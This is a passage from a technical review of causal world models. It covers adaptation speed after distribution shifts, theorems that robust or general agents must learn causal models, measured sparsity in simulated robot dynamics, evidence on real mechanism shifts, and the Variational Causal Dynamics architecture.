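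The score that Perry and colleagues use to find the graph avoids this problem because it counts how many mechanisms changed, not how long they take to relearn. If X and Y were dependent before the change, a hard intervention on the effect changes one mechanism in the causal model and two in the anticausal one. The count is therefore lower for the correct direction, even where the anticausal model adapts faster under gradient descent. However, the learner has to detect reliably which mechanisms changed.

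The asymmetry between cause and effect also appears beyond tables with two variables. Le Priol and colleagues found that, for ten-dimensional normal variables with a linear relationship, the causal model adapted slightly faster than the anticausal model after changes to the cause and equally fast after changes to the effect. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) added a third variable that influences both the cause and the effect. The causal model was again faster after a change to the cause, and the anticausal model was usually faster after a change to the effect. When only the third variable's distribution changed, the models tied, because both store that distribution the same way.

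### Graphs with 10 and 20 variables

Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, tested small neural networks on larger graphs. They generated random graphs of 10 and 20 variables at three densities, trained models on samples from them, and then set one variable to random values. The models had to predict each variable in a sample from the others.

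Every model had one separate network per variable, all of the same size. Apart from how they were trained, they differed only in the inputs each network could use:

- A causal model used only the parents of the variable. In one version the experimenters supplied the true graph, and in another the model learned it from data.
- An anticausal model used only the children.
- A "skeleton" model used both parents and children.
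- A monolithic model used all other variables. One version had ordinary training, and another had meta-learning, which trained it on many interventions so that it would adapt quickly.

Even the monolithic models used separate parameters for each variable, unlike a dense world model, which shares parameters across variables. The experiment is therefore a fairly clean test of the choice of inputs.

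With little training data and none from the changed environment, the causal models scored better than the monolithic ones. The gap was wider for sparser graphs and for graphs with more variables. It shrank as the training set grew, and with 1,000 samples all the models had similar average scores. The causal model that learned its graph needed more data than the one that was given the graph, but it caught up.

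The skeleton model, which isn't causal, had the best average score. It uses a variable's children to predict it, much as one might infer rain from open umbrellas, while the causal model doesn't use this evidence. But if somebody opens umbrellas at random, they are no longer evidence of rain, and a model that relies on them will predict badly. When Scherrer and colleagues scored the parents of the altered variable separately, all the models that used children could fail badly, especially on sparse graphs, while the causal models predicted about as well as before. A causal model is therefore the safer choice if nobody knows which variable will change, but its predictions are less accurate elsewhere.

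In the adaptation tests, the models trained on 1,000 samples and then took a few gradient steps on data from the changed environment. The structured models (all those with restricted inputs) adapted considerably faster than the monolithic ones, but the causal models were only slightly faster than the other structured ones. Monolithic models overfitted on one to ten new samples, sometimes after a single step. Meta-learning helped them mainly with the variable the experimenters altered.

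The sizes of the gradients show where each model changed. In the monolithic models, adaptation changed many networks whose variables had not been altered. Some of this was unavoidable, because a network that predicts a parent from its child needs correcting once the child no longer depends on the parent. In the causal models, adaptation mostly changed the altered variable's network. With enough data, updating every network gave almost the same result as updating only the one known to be affected.

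Scherrer and colleagues limited the updates by scoring each network on how badly it fitted the new samples and giving larger updates to those that fitted worst. This sped up adaptation, particularly for causal models trained on few samples.

### The choice of inputs in a world model

In a world model, time fixes the direction of the causal arrows from one state to the next. *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024) states this formally. If the next-state variables don't influence one another, every arrow runs from the current state or the action to the next state, and under standard assumptions the data determines the graph uniquely.

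This weakens the link to the two-variable results, both for changes to the cause and for changes to the effect's mechanism. For a transition model, a change in the cause's distribution is a change in the mix of current states. The model doesn't store that distribution, so it has nothing to relearn, and the 20-fold advantage doesn't arise. Putting a felt pad under a puck changes the effect's mechanism. The anticausal model can be faster in that case, but it would predict the present from the future, so it is no use for rollouts. The analysis of arrow direction is therefore not strong evidence for or against causal world models.

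When the time steps are long, their order no longer determines the direction of every causal arrow. If one puck hits another between two camera frames, the second puck's new position depends on something that happened within the same step. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) assumes there are no such simultaneous influences, while *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) tries to learn them along with the delayed ones.

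Otherwise, the learner chooses which parts of the current state to use for each prediction. In the experiments of Scherrer and colleagues, the skeleton model, which had the right connections without their directions, adapted almost as fast as the causal models and much faster than the monolithic ones. Most of the gain in speed seems to have come from leaving out unrelated variables, which a world model can also do.

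How much an unnecessary input slows adaptation depends on the form of the model. In a table, an extra input with 20 values turns each row into 20 copies, and adapting to a change requires updating all of them, so δ becomes 20 times as large. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) gets the same factor from a bound on the error. For a changed mechanism with c parents that each have k values, the bound is proportional to k^c divided by the number of new samples. For an unchanged mechanism, k^c is divided by the number of old samples instead, so an agent with plenty of old data needs hardly any new data for it.

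The bound for a changed mechanism assumes that the new rule could be anything, so the old data can't help in learning it. The distance argument, however, implies that small changes are easier to adapt to. For example, a thin pad alters a puck's drag only a little, so the old parameters are a good starting point.

In a linear model, such as the one for ten pucks, an unnecessary input whose weight is zero both before and after the change adds nothing to δ. It still slows learning, because every extra input adds noise to the gradients and so raises B in the bound. Neural networks don't satisfy the convexity assumption behind the bound, so distance is at best a rough guide to how fast they adapt.

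Leaving out inputs that aren't causes can also make predictions worse. Suppose the recorded state doesn't include how damp the table is, but someone leaves a cloth beside it on damp days. The cloth isn't a parent of any puck's motion, since moving it doesn't affect the pucks, but it helps predict how far they slide. A model that uses the cloth predicts better than one that ignores it, until someone puts the cloth there on a dry day.

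In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of choice for linear regression. Their example is predicting skin cancer in a new population, either from its causes alone or from its causes and a symptom whose link to the disease may differ there. Causal knowledge narrows the options to a few candidate sets of inputs. The learner trains one predictor per set on plentiful old data and uses a small new sample to choose among them.

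Whether this helps depends on the margins, which are how much worse the other candidate sets perform than the best one in the new environment. If the margins exceed roughly the logarithm of the number of candidate sets, divided by the number of new samples, the learner can identify the best set. If that set also predicts well enough, the learner needs on the order of d new samples instead of d/ε, where d is the number of inputs and ε is the acceptable excess error. For 40 inputs and ε = 0.01, that is about 40 samples instead of 4,000, up to constant factors.

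If the margins are smaller than that, no algorithm can reliably exploit the candidates. Kostin and colleagues also show that large changes produce large margins, so causal knowledge saves the most data when the environment has changed a lot. After a small change, the learner may well pick the wrong inputs, but this adds little to its error.

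## Must an agent that copes with many changes have learned a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent keeps making near-optimal decisions under a wide enough range of changes, an observer can reconstruct a causal model of the environment from those decisions. In that sense, any such agent must have causal knowledge, even if nobody built a causal graph into it. The proof concerns what information the agent must have, but the case for sparse causal models also depends on how the agent stores that information and how fast it can update it.

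### Decisions, shifts and regret

The theorems use a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph where one node is the agent's decision and another is the utility, a number the agent tries to maximize. The remaining nodes are chance variables, each with its own mechanism. Arrows run to the decision from the nodes the agent observes, and to the utility from the nodes that affect it.

In a small example, someone slides a puck from a fixed spot on the puck table, and an agent bets on whether it will stop short or reach the far wall. A correct bet has utility 1 and a wrong one has utility 0. The table may be damp or dry, which affects how far the puck slides, but the agent can't observe this before it bets. The graph has an arrow from dampness to the stopping place, and arrows from the stopping place and the bet to the utility.

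The environment changes through local interventions, which replace a variable's value with some function of that value alone. Fixing the table as damp is one example, and swapping "damp" and "dry" is another. Richens and Everitt chose this kind of change because it makes sense whatever the graph looks like, which may not be true of other soft interventions. For example, making dampness depend on where the puck stops would create a loop if the stopping place already depends on dampness.

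A mixture is a random choice among several local interventions, with fixed probabilities. The agent knows the mixture but not which intervention was chosen. Its regret is how much less expected utility it gets than the best policy for that mixture would.

Richens and Everitt prove three results:

1. If the agent's policy is optimal under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, directly or indirectly.
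2. If its regret is never more than δ, its policies determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ.
3. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret, for any utility function over the same variables and any known soft intervention. For small errors in the model, the regret grows in proportion to them.

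The first two results assume that the decision doesn't affect any chance variable that matters for the utility. They also assume that the best policy depends on how the chance variables are distributed, since otherwise an agent could be robust without knowing anything about them. Even then, the results hold only for "almost all" environments, though the exceptions require exact coincidences. For example, if a variable changed the spread of the payoffs but not their average, no shift in it would change the best decision, so the agent could ignore it.

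### Recovering a probability from a bet

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's best decision changes. Suppose the puck stops short 70% of the time on a damp table and 10% on a dry one (probabilities from Ceriscioli and Mohan's 2025 workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*). An observer knows the payoffs and can choose the interventions, but sees only the agent's bets.

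The observer first considers two interventions. One fixes the table as damp, which makes "short" the better bet. The other places the puck against the wall by hand, which makes "wall" the better bet. The observer then mixes them, using the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. The chances of winning are

"short": 0.7q

"wall": 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q

The two are equal when q = 1 / 1.4 = 5/7. An optimal agent bets "wall" below that value and "short" above it. The observer tries many values of q, finds that the agent switches bets at 5/7, and calculates 1 / (2 × 5/7) = 0.7, the probability that the puck stops short on a damp table.

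On a dry table, "wall" is the better bet, so the observer mixes in an intervention that places the puck short of the wall. The bet now flips at q = 5/9, so the puck reaches the wall with probability 1 / (2 × 5/9) = 0.9 and stops short with probability 0.1. Because this differs from 0.7, there must be an arrow from dampness to the stopping place.

Finally, the observer leaves the dampness alone. Suppose the flip comes at q = 5/6, which means the puck stops short 40% of the time overall. Since 0.4 is halfway between 0.1 and 0.7, the table must be damp half the time. In larger graphs, the proof works backwards from the utility in the same way, using the probabilities already found to solve for the next ones.

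The observer's estimates are less exact when the agent is only near-optimal. With a regret of up to 0.05, the agent could switch bets anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75 in the damp case, so the estimated chance of stopping short could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.74. For the dry table, it would be between 0.05 and 0.14. These ranges are far apart, so the observer can still tell that the arrow exists. If dampness changed the probability by only a few percentage points, the ranges could overlap. The proof includes an arrow only when the ranges don't overlap, so the recovered graph contains no false arrows, though it may miss weak ones.

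Richens and Everitt also tested a simple version of the method on 1,000 random environments. Each had a binary decision and two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. The simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the regret bound. When the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift, the method found the correct causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that the method tolerates fairly large mistakes. However, the graphs were as small as possible, and the agent's policies were computed from the true environment rather than learned.

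### How demanding is the assumed robustness?

The first theorem assumes an agent that copes with a very large set of changes. A binary variable has four local interventions: leaving it alone, swapping its values, setting it to 0 and setting it to 1. Ten binary variables therefore have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations of interventions. Mixing these can produce every possible distribution over the variables. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, a post on the research site Alignment Forum, points out that a broader class of interventions makes the assumed agent less realistic.

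Many of these changes are also far from sparse. The proof isolates one mechanism by setting every variable to a fixed value, except those on a path from that mechanism to the decision or the utility. So if natural changes are sparse, as the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis holds, the theorem doesn't cover an agent that copes only with natural changes. Richens and Everitt expect such an agent would still have some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

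The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt defend this assumption on the grounds that the information only makes the task easier. An agent that can manage without it could ignore it, so the theorem covers that agent too. The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that such an agent can exist. A puck with a felt pad under it may look like an ordinary one until somebody pushes it. If the two pucks call for different first pushes, no agent can choose the best push in both cases without being told which puck it has. It has to gather evidence first, for example by keeping a belief about which shift has occurred, as in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026).

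The theorem also doesn't restrict how the agent arrives at its policy after each shift. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who adapts to each new group of patients by trial and error. The doctor might start with no causal model and learn a good policy from scratch for each group. An observer could still reconstruct the causal model from the full set of policies, but much of the information in it would have come from the new patients. The theorem therefore shows prior causal knowledge only in agents that cope zero-shot.

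A zero-shot agent has to get this knowledge from its training data or from built-in assumptions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier that predicts a label from features the label causes. Data from a single environment usually fits both causal directions, so without further assumptions no amount of it can guarantee low regret after every known shift. Unlabelled features from changed environments can help, because if an intervention on the label changes the distribution of the features, the label must influence them. The case for sparse models assumes that the causal structure can be learned, and a dense model this robust would also depend on that assumption.

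### Agents whose actions change the environment

The original theorems cover only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a bet on a puck's movement, so they don't apply to most uses of a world model. Richens and Everitt expected the results to extend to actions that do affect it, such as pushing the puck, since the restriction mainly simplified the proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved such an extension and applied it to sequential decisions in partially observed environments. Under some conditions, one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model, from which an observer can calculate the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

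The method in the workshop version by Ceriscioli and Mohan uses the same flip points, but it assumes the observer already knows which variables the decision directly affects and how they respond. In one example, an agent controls a sprinkler and wants wet grass without wasting water. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet. If the observer already knows how the grass responds to rain and the sprinkler, the method can recover how the chance of rain depends on the month.

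On the puck table, the observer would similarly have to know how a push sets a puck moving, and could recover only mechanisms that the push doesn't directly affect. This is a serious limitation, because the effects of an agent's own actions are among the most important things its world model has to predict.

The workshop version also assumes optimal policies. It requires that no decision be the best for every setting of the other variables that enter the utility, which replaces the weaker condition that the best policy depends on the environment. In an earlier version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), Ceriscioli and Mohan wrote that they were still working on agents with some regret.

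### New goals instead of new environments

A related theorem keeps the environment fixed and changes the goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue many goals, each made up of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent fully observes, and it can get from any state to any other. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then estimate the probability P of any transition from the agent's choices, with

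error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 50 steps, and at most 0.011 if it can handle goals of 5,000 steps. The bound can be small even when the failure rate is high, if the goals are long enough. With δ = 0.9 and 5,000 steps, it is 0.032.

The proof again depends on finding a point where the agent's choice flips. Suppose the agent must repeat the same push 20 times from the same starting state, and each push has a 70% chance of making the red puck hit the blue one. The observer offers two ways to succeed, at most r hits or more than r hits, and the agent's first action shows which one it is aiming for. When r is low, the agent should aim for more than r hits. It should switch when r reaches 14, the median number of hits, so the observer can estimate the probability as about 14/20.

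The result doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, because it only has to identify the action most likely to work, not estimate how likely it is to work.

Another experiment tested model recovery in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. But if an agent did well on average, the recovered model was still accurate, and its average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

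Later proofs support this. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement to do well on every goal with a limit on average regret, and also allows agents that act partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) likewise shows that randomising doesn't let agents avoid learning about their environment, and proves that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

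Nayebi points out that when an agent can't see the full state, different hidden dynamics can produce identical observations, so good performance doesn't always determine the true transition probabilities. Good performance does require a memory that separates histories when they call for different predictions, but only if the agent's tasks test the difference.

A model that is good enough for new goals may not be good enough for changed environments. Suppose the red and blue pucks both move between two camera frames. The transition function gives the probability of every pair of new positions, which is all the agent needs for planning on the unchanged table. But it may not show which puck moved the other, and the agent needs to know that if someone glues down the red one. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing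 new goals. Nayebi finds the same gap under the weaker assumptions.

### Causal knowledge without causal architecture

In both sets of theorems, it is the observer who extracts the model. In the betting example, the agent could store the rule "bet short if q is above 5/7" without storing the number 0.7 or the arrow from dampness. A huge table listing the best decision for every shift would also satisfy the theorem. Richens and Everitt call a robust policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that each can be calculated from the other. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its world model for planning.

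If a dense version of the linear ten-puck model has learned the dynamics accurately, most of its coefficients are close to zero and the rest correspond to the edges of the causal graph, so it contains the same causal knowledge as the sparse model. It can also predict the effect of a known change to the current state, such as halving a puck's velocity, by applying its coefficients to the new value.

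After someone sticks a felt pad under a puck, a dense learner that refits every coefficient in the changed rows still needs more transitions than the sparse one. The dense learner could close this gap by finding which coefficients are near zero and keeping them there while it adapts. It would then be using its causal knowledge to constrain learning, which neither theorem requires. Both theorems also hold when the true graph is dense.

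Richens and colleagues argue that because general agents can't avoid learning a world model, there is less reason to prefer "model-free" methods, which train a policy without an explicit model, and more reason to build the model explicitly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which develops a world model for language-based agents, cites the theorem to support this approach. But the theorem applies equally to model-free agents, so one that becomes general enough has also learned a world model. An explicit model may still be easier to train, inspect or update, but showing this requires comparing the two approaches, including tests of trained agents that have no explicit graph.

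## Are real dynamics sparse, and do changes touch only a few mechanisms?

The ten-puck example assumed both a sparse graph and a sparse change, but neither implies the other. Ten pucks that never touch have a sparse graph, but waxing the table changes how all of them slide.

### Missing arrows in simulated robots

A graph's sparsity is easiest to check in a simulator, where the true transition function is a computer program. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) differentiated this program for eight control tasks from MuJoCo Playground, a collection of simulated robots. At each step they calculated the Jacobian, a grid with one row for each next-state variable and one column for each current variable. Each entry is the rate at which the next-state variable changes with the current one.

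If the causal graph has no arrow from one variable to another, the corresponding entry must be zero. But a zero in a single state doesn't prove that the arrow is missing. For example, y = x² has a derivative of zero at x = 0, even though y depends on x. The arrow is missing if the derivative is zero in every possible state, because then y never responds to x.

Pandaram and colleagues checked a million steps per task and treated any entry below 10⁻¹² as zero. Some entries that were zero at every step might be nonzero in states the robot never reached, so the counts are upper limits on the number of missing arrows.

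| Task | State variables | State entries that were always zero |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 0 of 16 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 8 | 0 of 64 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 6 | 0 of 36 |
| Turning an object with a finger | 6 | 0 of 36 |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 4 | 3 of 16 (18.8%) |
| Running, cheetah-like robot | 18 | 17 of 324 (5.2%) |
| Running, two-legged walker | 18 | 17 of 324 (5.2%) |
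| Swimming | 16 | 30 of 256 (11.7%) |

In every task, every entry for actions was nonzero at least once. By comparison, 87.5% of the state coefficients in the ten-puck example were zero.

The few zeros in the table probably appear because one position coordinate, or two for the swimmer, affects only its own next value. The distance a robot has already run is a coordinate of this kind. One such coordinate would produce 17 zeros in an 18-variable state and 3 in a 4-variable state, and two would produce 30 in the swimmer's 16-variable state, which matches the table. A world model with the correct global graph for the cheetah would leave out only 17 of 324 connections, which would save very little data.

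The density arises partly because a robot's links are rigidly joined, so a torque at one joint also accelerates the others. The length of the time step probably contributes too. Over an instant, the pole's angle affects the cart's velocity but not its position. By the end of a simulator step, though, the changed velocity has moved the cart.

All eight tasks involve a single body with at most one loose object, and a scene with many separate objects could well be sparser. The results also apply only to the simulator's own state variables. Pandaram and colleagues couldn't repeat the analysis on camera images, because an image doesn't fully determine the state and so has no true Jacobian in general. The data came from trained agents with some added randomness, but more varied data could only reduce the number of Jacobian entries that are always zero.

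### Sparsity that depends on contact

Many entries of the Jacobian were zero for part of the time. In the finger tasks, it had more zeros while the object spun freely than while the finger pushed it. In the ball-and-cup task, it had many zeros while the string was loose and few when the string was taut or the ball was in the cup. For the running robots, the number of zeros varied with the gait. The share of zeros took only a few distinct values in each task, presumably one for each pattern of contact.

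Most entries also stayed zero or nonzero for several steps before switching, except in the two-joint arm, where they never switched. This supports the idea of a local causal graph that stays the same for a while and then changes abruptly, at least for robots that make and break contact. How often each pattern occurs depends on the agent's behaviour, so a clumsier agent might spend much more or much less time in the sparse states.

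Pandaram and colleagues then tested whether a neural network would learn this sparsity from ordinary training. They trained a network with two layers of 512 units to predict the next state, and treated entries of its Jacobian below 10⁻⁶ as zero. The trained network had more zeros than an untrained one, but far fewer than the true dynamics have. Adding the true Jacobian to the training objective increased the number of zeros, but still left orders of magnitude too few. A penalty on all the entries also produced more zeros, but made the predictions worse.

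This is a strict test, because a smooth network rarely produces an influence of almost exactly zero, and an influence of 10⁻⁵ may be harmless. None of the objectives that used the true Jacobian significantly changed the accuracy of next-state predictions, so the missing zeros seem to have done little harm on familiar data. Pandaram and colleagues expect them to do more harm in long rollouts and new situations, but they didn't test either.

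### Counting the rules that change

Whether changes are sparse is a separate question, and the answer depends on what one counts. The table below counts in two ways. The first is for a model with one rule per state variable, where each position rule just adds the current velocity times the time step. The second is for a model written in terms of physical constants.

| Change | Rules that change | Constants that change |
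|---|---|---|
| Felt pad under one of ten pucks | 2 of 40 | 1 |
| Wax on the whole table | 20 of 40 | 1 |
| Stronger gravity, level table | 20 of 40 | 1 |
| Heavier load on a six-joint robot arm | 6 of 12 | 1 to 10 |
| New camera angle, ten pucks | 0 of 40 | up to 6, all in the camera |

Wax affects the velocities of all ten pucks. Stronger gravity does too, because it presses the pucks harder against the table, which increases friction.

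A six-joint robot arm has six joint angles and six joint velocities. A load in its hand pulls on the joints and makes them harder to accelerate, so in general the rules for all six velocities change. A small weight at a known point adds only one constant, its mass, while an unknown rigid load adds ten: one for its mass, three for its centre of mass and six for how the mass is spread out. A worn motor at one joint would also change the rules for several velocities, because its torque moves the other joints too. When the graph is dense, a fault in one part can change the rules for many variables.

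A new camera angle changes only the rule that turns the state into an image, but it can change every pixel. Schölkopf and colleagues note that when a finger pushes a cube, the change is sparse in terms of their positions but affects many pixels, and that a change of camera or lighting may affect all the pixels. If the encoder outputs wrong positions for every puck after the camera moves, an agent that uses prediction errors to find changed mechanisms could conclude that all 40 rules have changed when none has.

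### One constant behind many mechanisms

The difference between the two counts affects how much data a model needs. Suppose a puck's velocity, while it isn't touching another puck, follows the rule

next velocity = (1 − c × k) × velocity

where c describes the table and k describes the underside of that puck. At first c is 0.02 and every k is 1, so each puck keeps 98% of its speed per step. Wax halves c to 0.01, and every puck now keeps 99%. A model that stores c has one number to relearn, while a model that stores a separate coefficient for each velocity has 20. If instead a felt pad triples k for one puck, that puck keeps 94% of its speed. The first model again has one number to relearn, and the second has two.

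After the waxing, a model with a shared c can learn from one sliding puck and correctly predict the other nine, while a model with completely separate rules needs data from each puck. Storing mechanisms separately protects the unchanged ones from a local change, but it prevents the model from using one puck's motion to correct its predictions for the others.

The model can use c only if it has learned that c exists. If every training table had the same friction, nothing in the data would show that the 20 coefficients have a common source. Either the training data must include tables with different friction, or the designer must build c into the model.

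Even then, the agent may not be able to tell which constant has changed. If friction is proportional to weight, as it roughly is for dry surfaces, doubling gravity slows a sliding puck as much as doubling the table's friction does. An agent that picks the wrong explanation would still predict the sliding correctly but would be wrong about a puck that falls off the edge.

This freedom in choosing constants also makes the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis hard to test. Just as a wetness variable made the spilled drink a sparse change, an "environment" variable with arrows to everything that changes would make any change sparse. Perry and colleagues use such a variable in their proofs, but only to label where each sample came from. The hypothesis is therefore testable only if someone chooses the variables and the form of the rules before seeing the change.

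Perry and colleagues suggest that whether changes are sparse also depends on the model's level of detail. The microscopic laws of physics don't change between environments, so a model at that level has no mechanism shifts. In a very coarse model, every mechanism may shift, because the model leaves out so many causes. They expect changes to be sparse somewhere between these two levels.

### Evidence from real shifts

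The formal version of the hypothesis in Perry and colleagues' paper requires only that at least one mechanism changes and at least one stays the same, so a change to 39 of the 40 puck variables would count as sparse. This weak assumption can be enough to find the causal graph, given enough environments, but it wouldn't save much data during adaptation.

Most of their tests used simulated data, in which they chose the number of changes themselves. The one real dataset covered 11 proteins in cells under nine experimental conditions. The arrows their method found mostly matched the accepted network, which is some evidence that the changes were sparse enough for the method to work. They still describe sparsity as "not easily verifiable" and the hypothesis as "not a fact".

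Laboratory data is also a favourable case. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes that each mechanism differs between two settings less than half the time, and defends this by noting that biological interventions usually target one feature at a time. That is a good reason to expect sparse changes in an experiment, but a robot that moves to a new building may meet a new floor, new lighting and new objects at once. The same paper shows that the number of observed changes can be misleading, because a change in a hidden cause of two variables may make both appear to have new mechanisms when neither does.

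Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test on medical images in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*. They studied a model that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. Its performance can drop because a new hospital's scanners produce different images or because a new expert draws the outlines differently. The researchers estimated how the model would perform if only one of these mechanisms changed, by giving more weight to the training cases that resembled the new data in that respect. They then averaged over the possible orders of the changes, much as Budhathoki and colleagues did.

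When the expert changed, the outlining mechanism accounted for a 7.4% loss on a standard measure of overlap, and the scanning mechanism for 1.6%. When the hospital changed, scanning accounted for 6.5% and outlining for 2.6%. The mechanism that was supposed to change had the larger effect in both cases, but the other also contributed. Gordaliza and colleagues conclude that in practice "mechanisms rarely shift in complete isolation". Their data came from only 53 patients, and the attributions had standard deviations of up to 9.1%, so some of the smaller contributions could be noise.

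The study covers only two mechanisms, so it also can't show whether a change to a larger system would affect few or many of its parts. Extending it would be hard because, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes, this kind of attribution needs a known causal graph and labelled data from both environments. Budhathoki and colleagues make only a modest claim about sparsity, that "sometimes only some of them change".

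Most studies of real shifts divide the data even more coarsely, into the inputs X and the relationship between X and an outcome Y. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared 172 pairs of distributions from eight tabular datasets and found that changes in the relationship were the most common kind. This is a problem for methods that assume a stable relationship, but it doesn't show that each change affected many mechanisms. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), such changes are common in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden common causes. A change in one unrecorded variable could then alter the whole relationship, as dampness would on the puck table.

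Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, measured both parts in 680 psychology and social science studies, which tested 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. They used the results at one site to predict a range for the results at another. When they adjusted only for differences in participants' recorded traits, such as age and education, the actual result fell outside the range too often, so the relationship between traits and outcomes must also have differed. On a standardised scale, though, this second difference was often smaller than the difference in traits. The sites were all trying to follow the same procedure, and Jin and colleagues warn against applying the finding to deliberate changes, such as recruiting a different age group.

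Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, argue that many real shifts affect everything slightly. In their model, many small random changes make some outcomes slightly more likely and others slightly less, so no part of the distribution needs to stay fixed. They support this with data on gene activity in 44 human tissues. For 1,000 random pairs of genes, they measured how strongly the two genes varied together in each tissue. When the values from two tissues are plotted against each other, some pairs of tissues lie close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.71 in one case, while other pairs of tissues show almost no relationship. Their model explains these patterns with a single similarity number for each pair of tissues.

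But they didn't divide the gene data into causal mechanisms. A few regulatory genes that differ between tissues could change the activity of thousands of others, and that would be a sparse change in the causal graph. Their account seems more convincing for environments that are nominally the same, such as two robots of the same model with slightly different wear in every joint. But if each difference is small, the world model may need little relearning even though every mechanism has changed. Perry and colleagues similarly note that dense changes can look sparse if only a few are large enough to detect.

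## How can a world model learn one causal graph and relearn only the changed part?

To relearn only the changed part, a world model needs suitable variables, a causal graph over them, and a way to tell which mechanism has changed. *Variational Causal Dynamics* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2022) describes a model that learns all three together from recordings of several environments, using one global graph. Two years later, the same researchers turned to local graphs with SPARTAN.

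### One network per variable and two masks

An encoder first turns each observation into a list of latent variables, z, which are numbers that the model learns to compute without labels. A typical recurrent world model passes the whole list to one network, which predicts the whole next list. Variational Causal Dynamics instead has a separate small network for each latent variable, which outputs a normal distribution for that variable's next value. Each network also has its own memory, which can supply information missing from a single observation, such as velocities.

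Two masks, which are grids of zeros and ones, control these networks. The first mask, M, is the causal graph. It has a 1 wherever a latent variable or part of the action is a parent of the variable being predicted, and it hides everything else from that variable's network. The second mask, R, has a row for each altered environment and a column for each latent variable. A 1 means that the variable's mechanism in that environment differs from the ordinary one. The transition function for environment k is

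pᵏ(z′ | z, a) = ∏ᵢ pᵢ⁰(zᵢ′ | Mᵢ ⊙ [z, a])^(1 − Rₖᵢ) × pᵢᵏ(zᵢ′ | Mᵢ ⊙ [z, a])^(Rₖᵢ)

Here ∏ᵢ is the product over all the latent variables, and Mᵢ ⊙ [z, a] is the list of latent variables and action values with every non-parent set to zero. The exponents determine which mechanism the model uses for each variable. If Rₖᵢ is 0, the second factor equals 1 and the model uses pᵢ⁰, which all environments share. It uses pᵢᵏ, which is specific to environment k, if Rₖᵢ is 1. For a puck table with a felt pad under the blue puck, R should have ones only for the blue puck's velocities.

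### Learning the masks and adapting

Gradient descent can't gradually adjust a number that has to be 0 or 1. The model therefore stores a probability for each entry and draws the masks at random during training. If draws that include an arrow lead to better predictions than draws without it, training raises the arrow's probability. The learner knows which environment each recording came from, but not what is different there. Over all environments, it maximises

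fit to the data − λ_G × (expected number of arrows) − λ_I × (expected number of changed mechanisms)

The fit term is the evidence lower bound, a standard substitute for the log-likelihood in models with latent variables. It is high if a decoder reconstructs each observation from the latent variables and the transition function predicts the latent variables that the encoder computes from the next observation. Both penalty weights, λ_G and λ_I, were 0.01 in the experiments.

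The penalties also affect the encoder. An encoder that mixes the variables makes a sparse change look dense, so it needs more arrows and more changed mechanisms to fit the data equally well. Lei and colleagues rely on this to steer the encoder towards the right variables.

In a new environment, the learner keeps the encoder, the graph and the ordinary mechanisms. It adds a new row to R and a new set of networks, then fits both to the new data with the same penalty on changed mechanisms. Replacing a mechanism that still predicts well would incur the penalty and improve the fit very little, so the learner tends to keep it. A single training run therefore both identifies the changed mechanism and relearns it.

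The method assumes that a change never adds an arrow, that no variable influences another within a time step, and that a given state always produces the same observation. If the graph has no arrow between two pucks and someone glues magnets to them, the adapted model can't represent the force between them. Moving the camera would violate the last assumption.

### Four particles joined by forces

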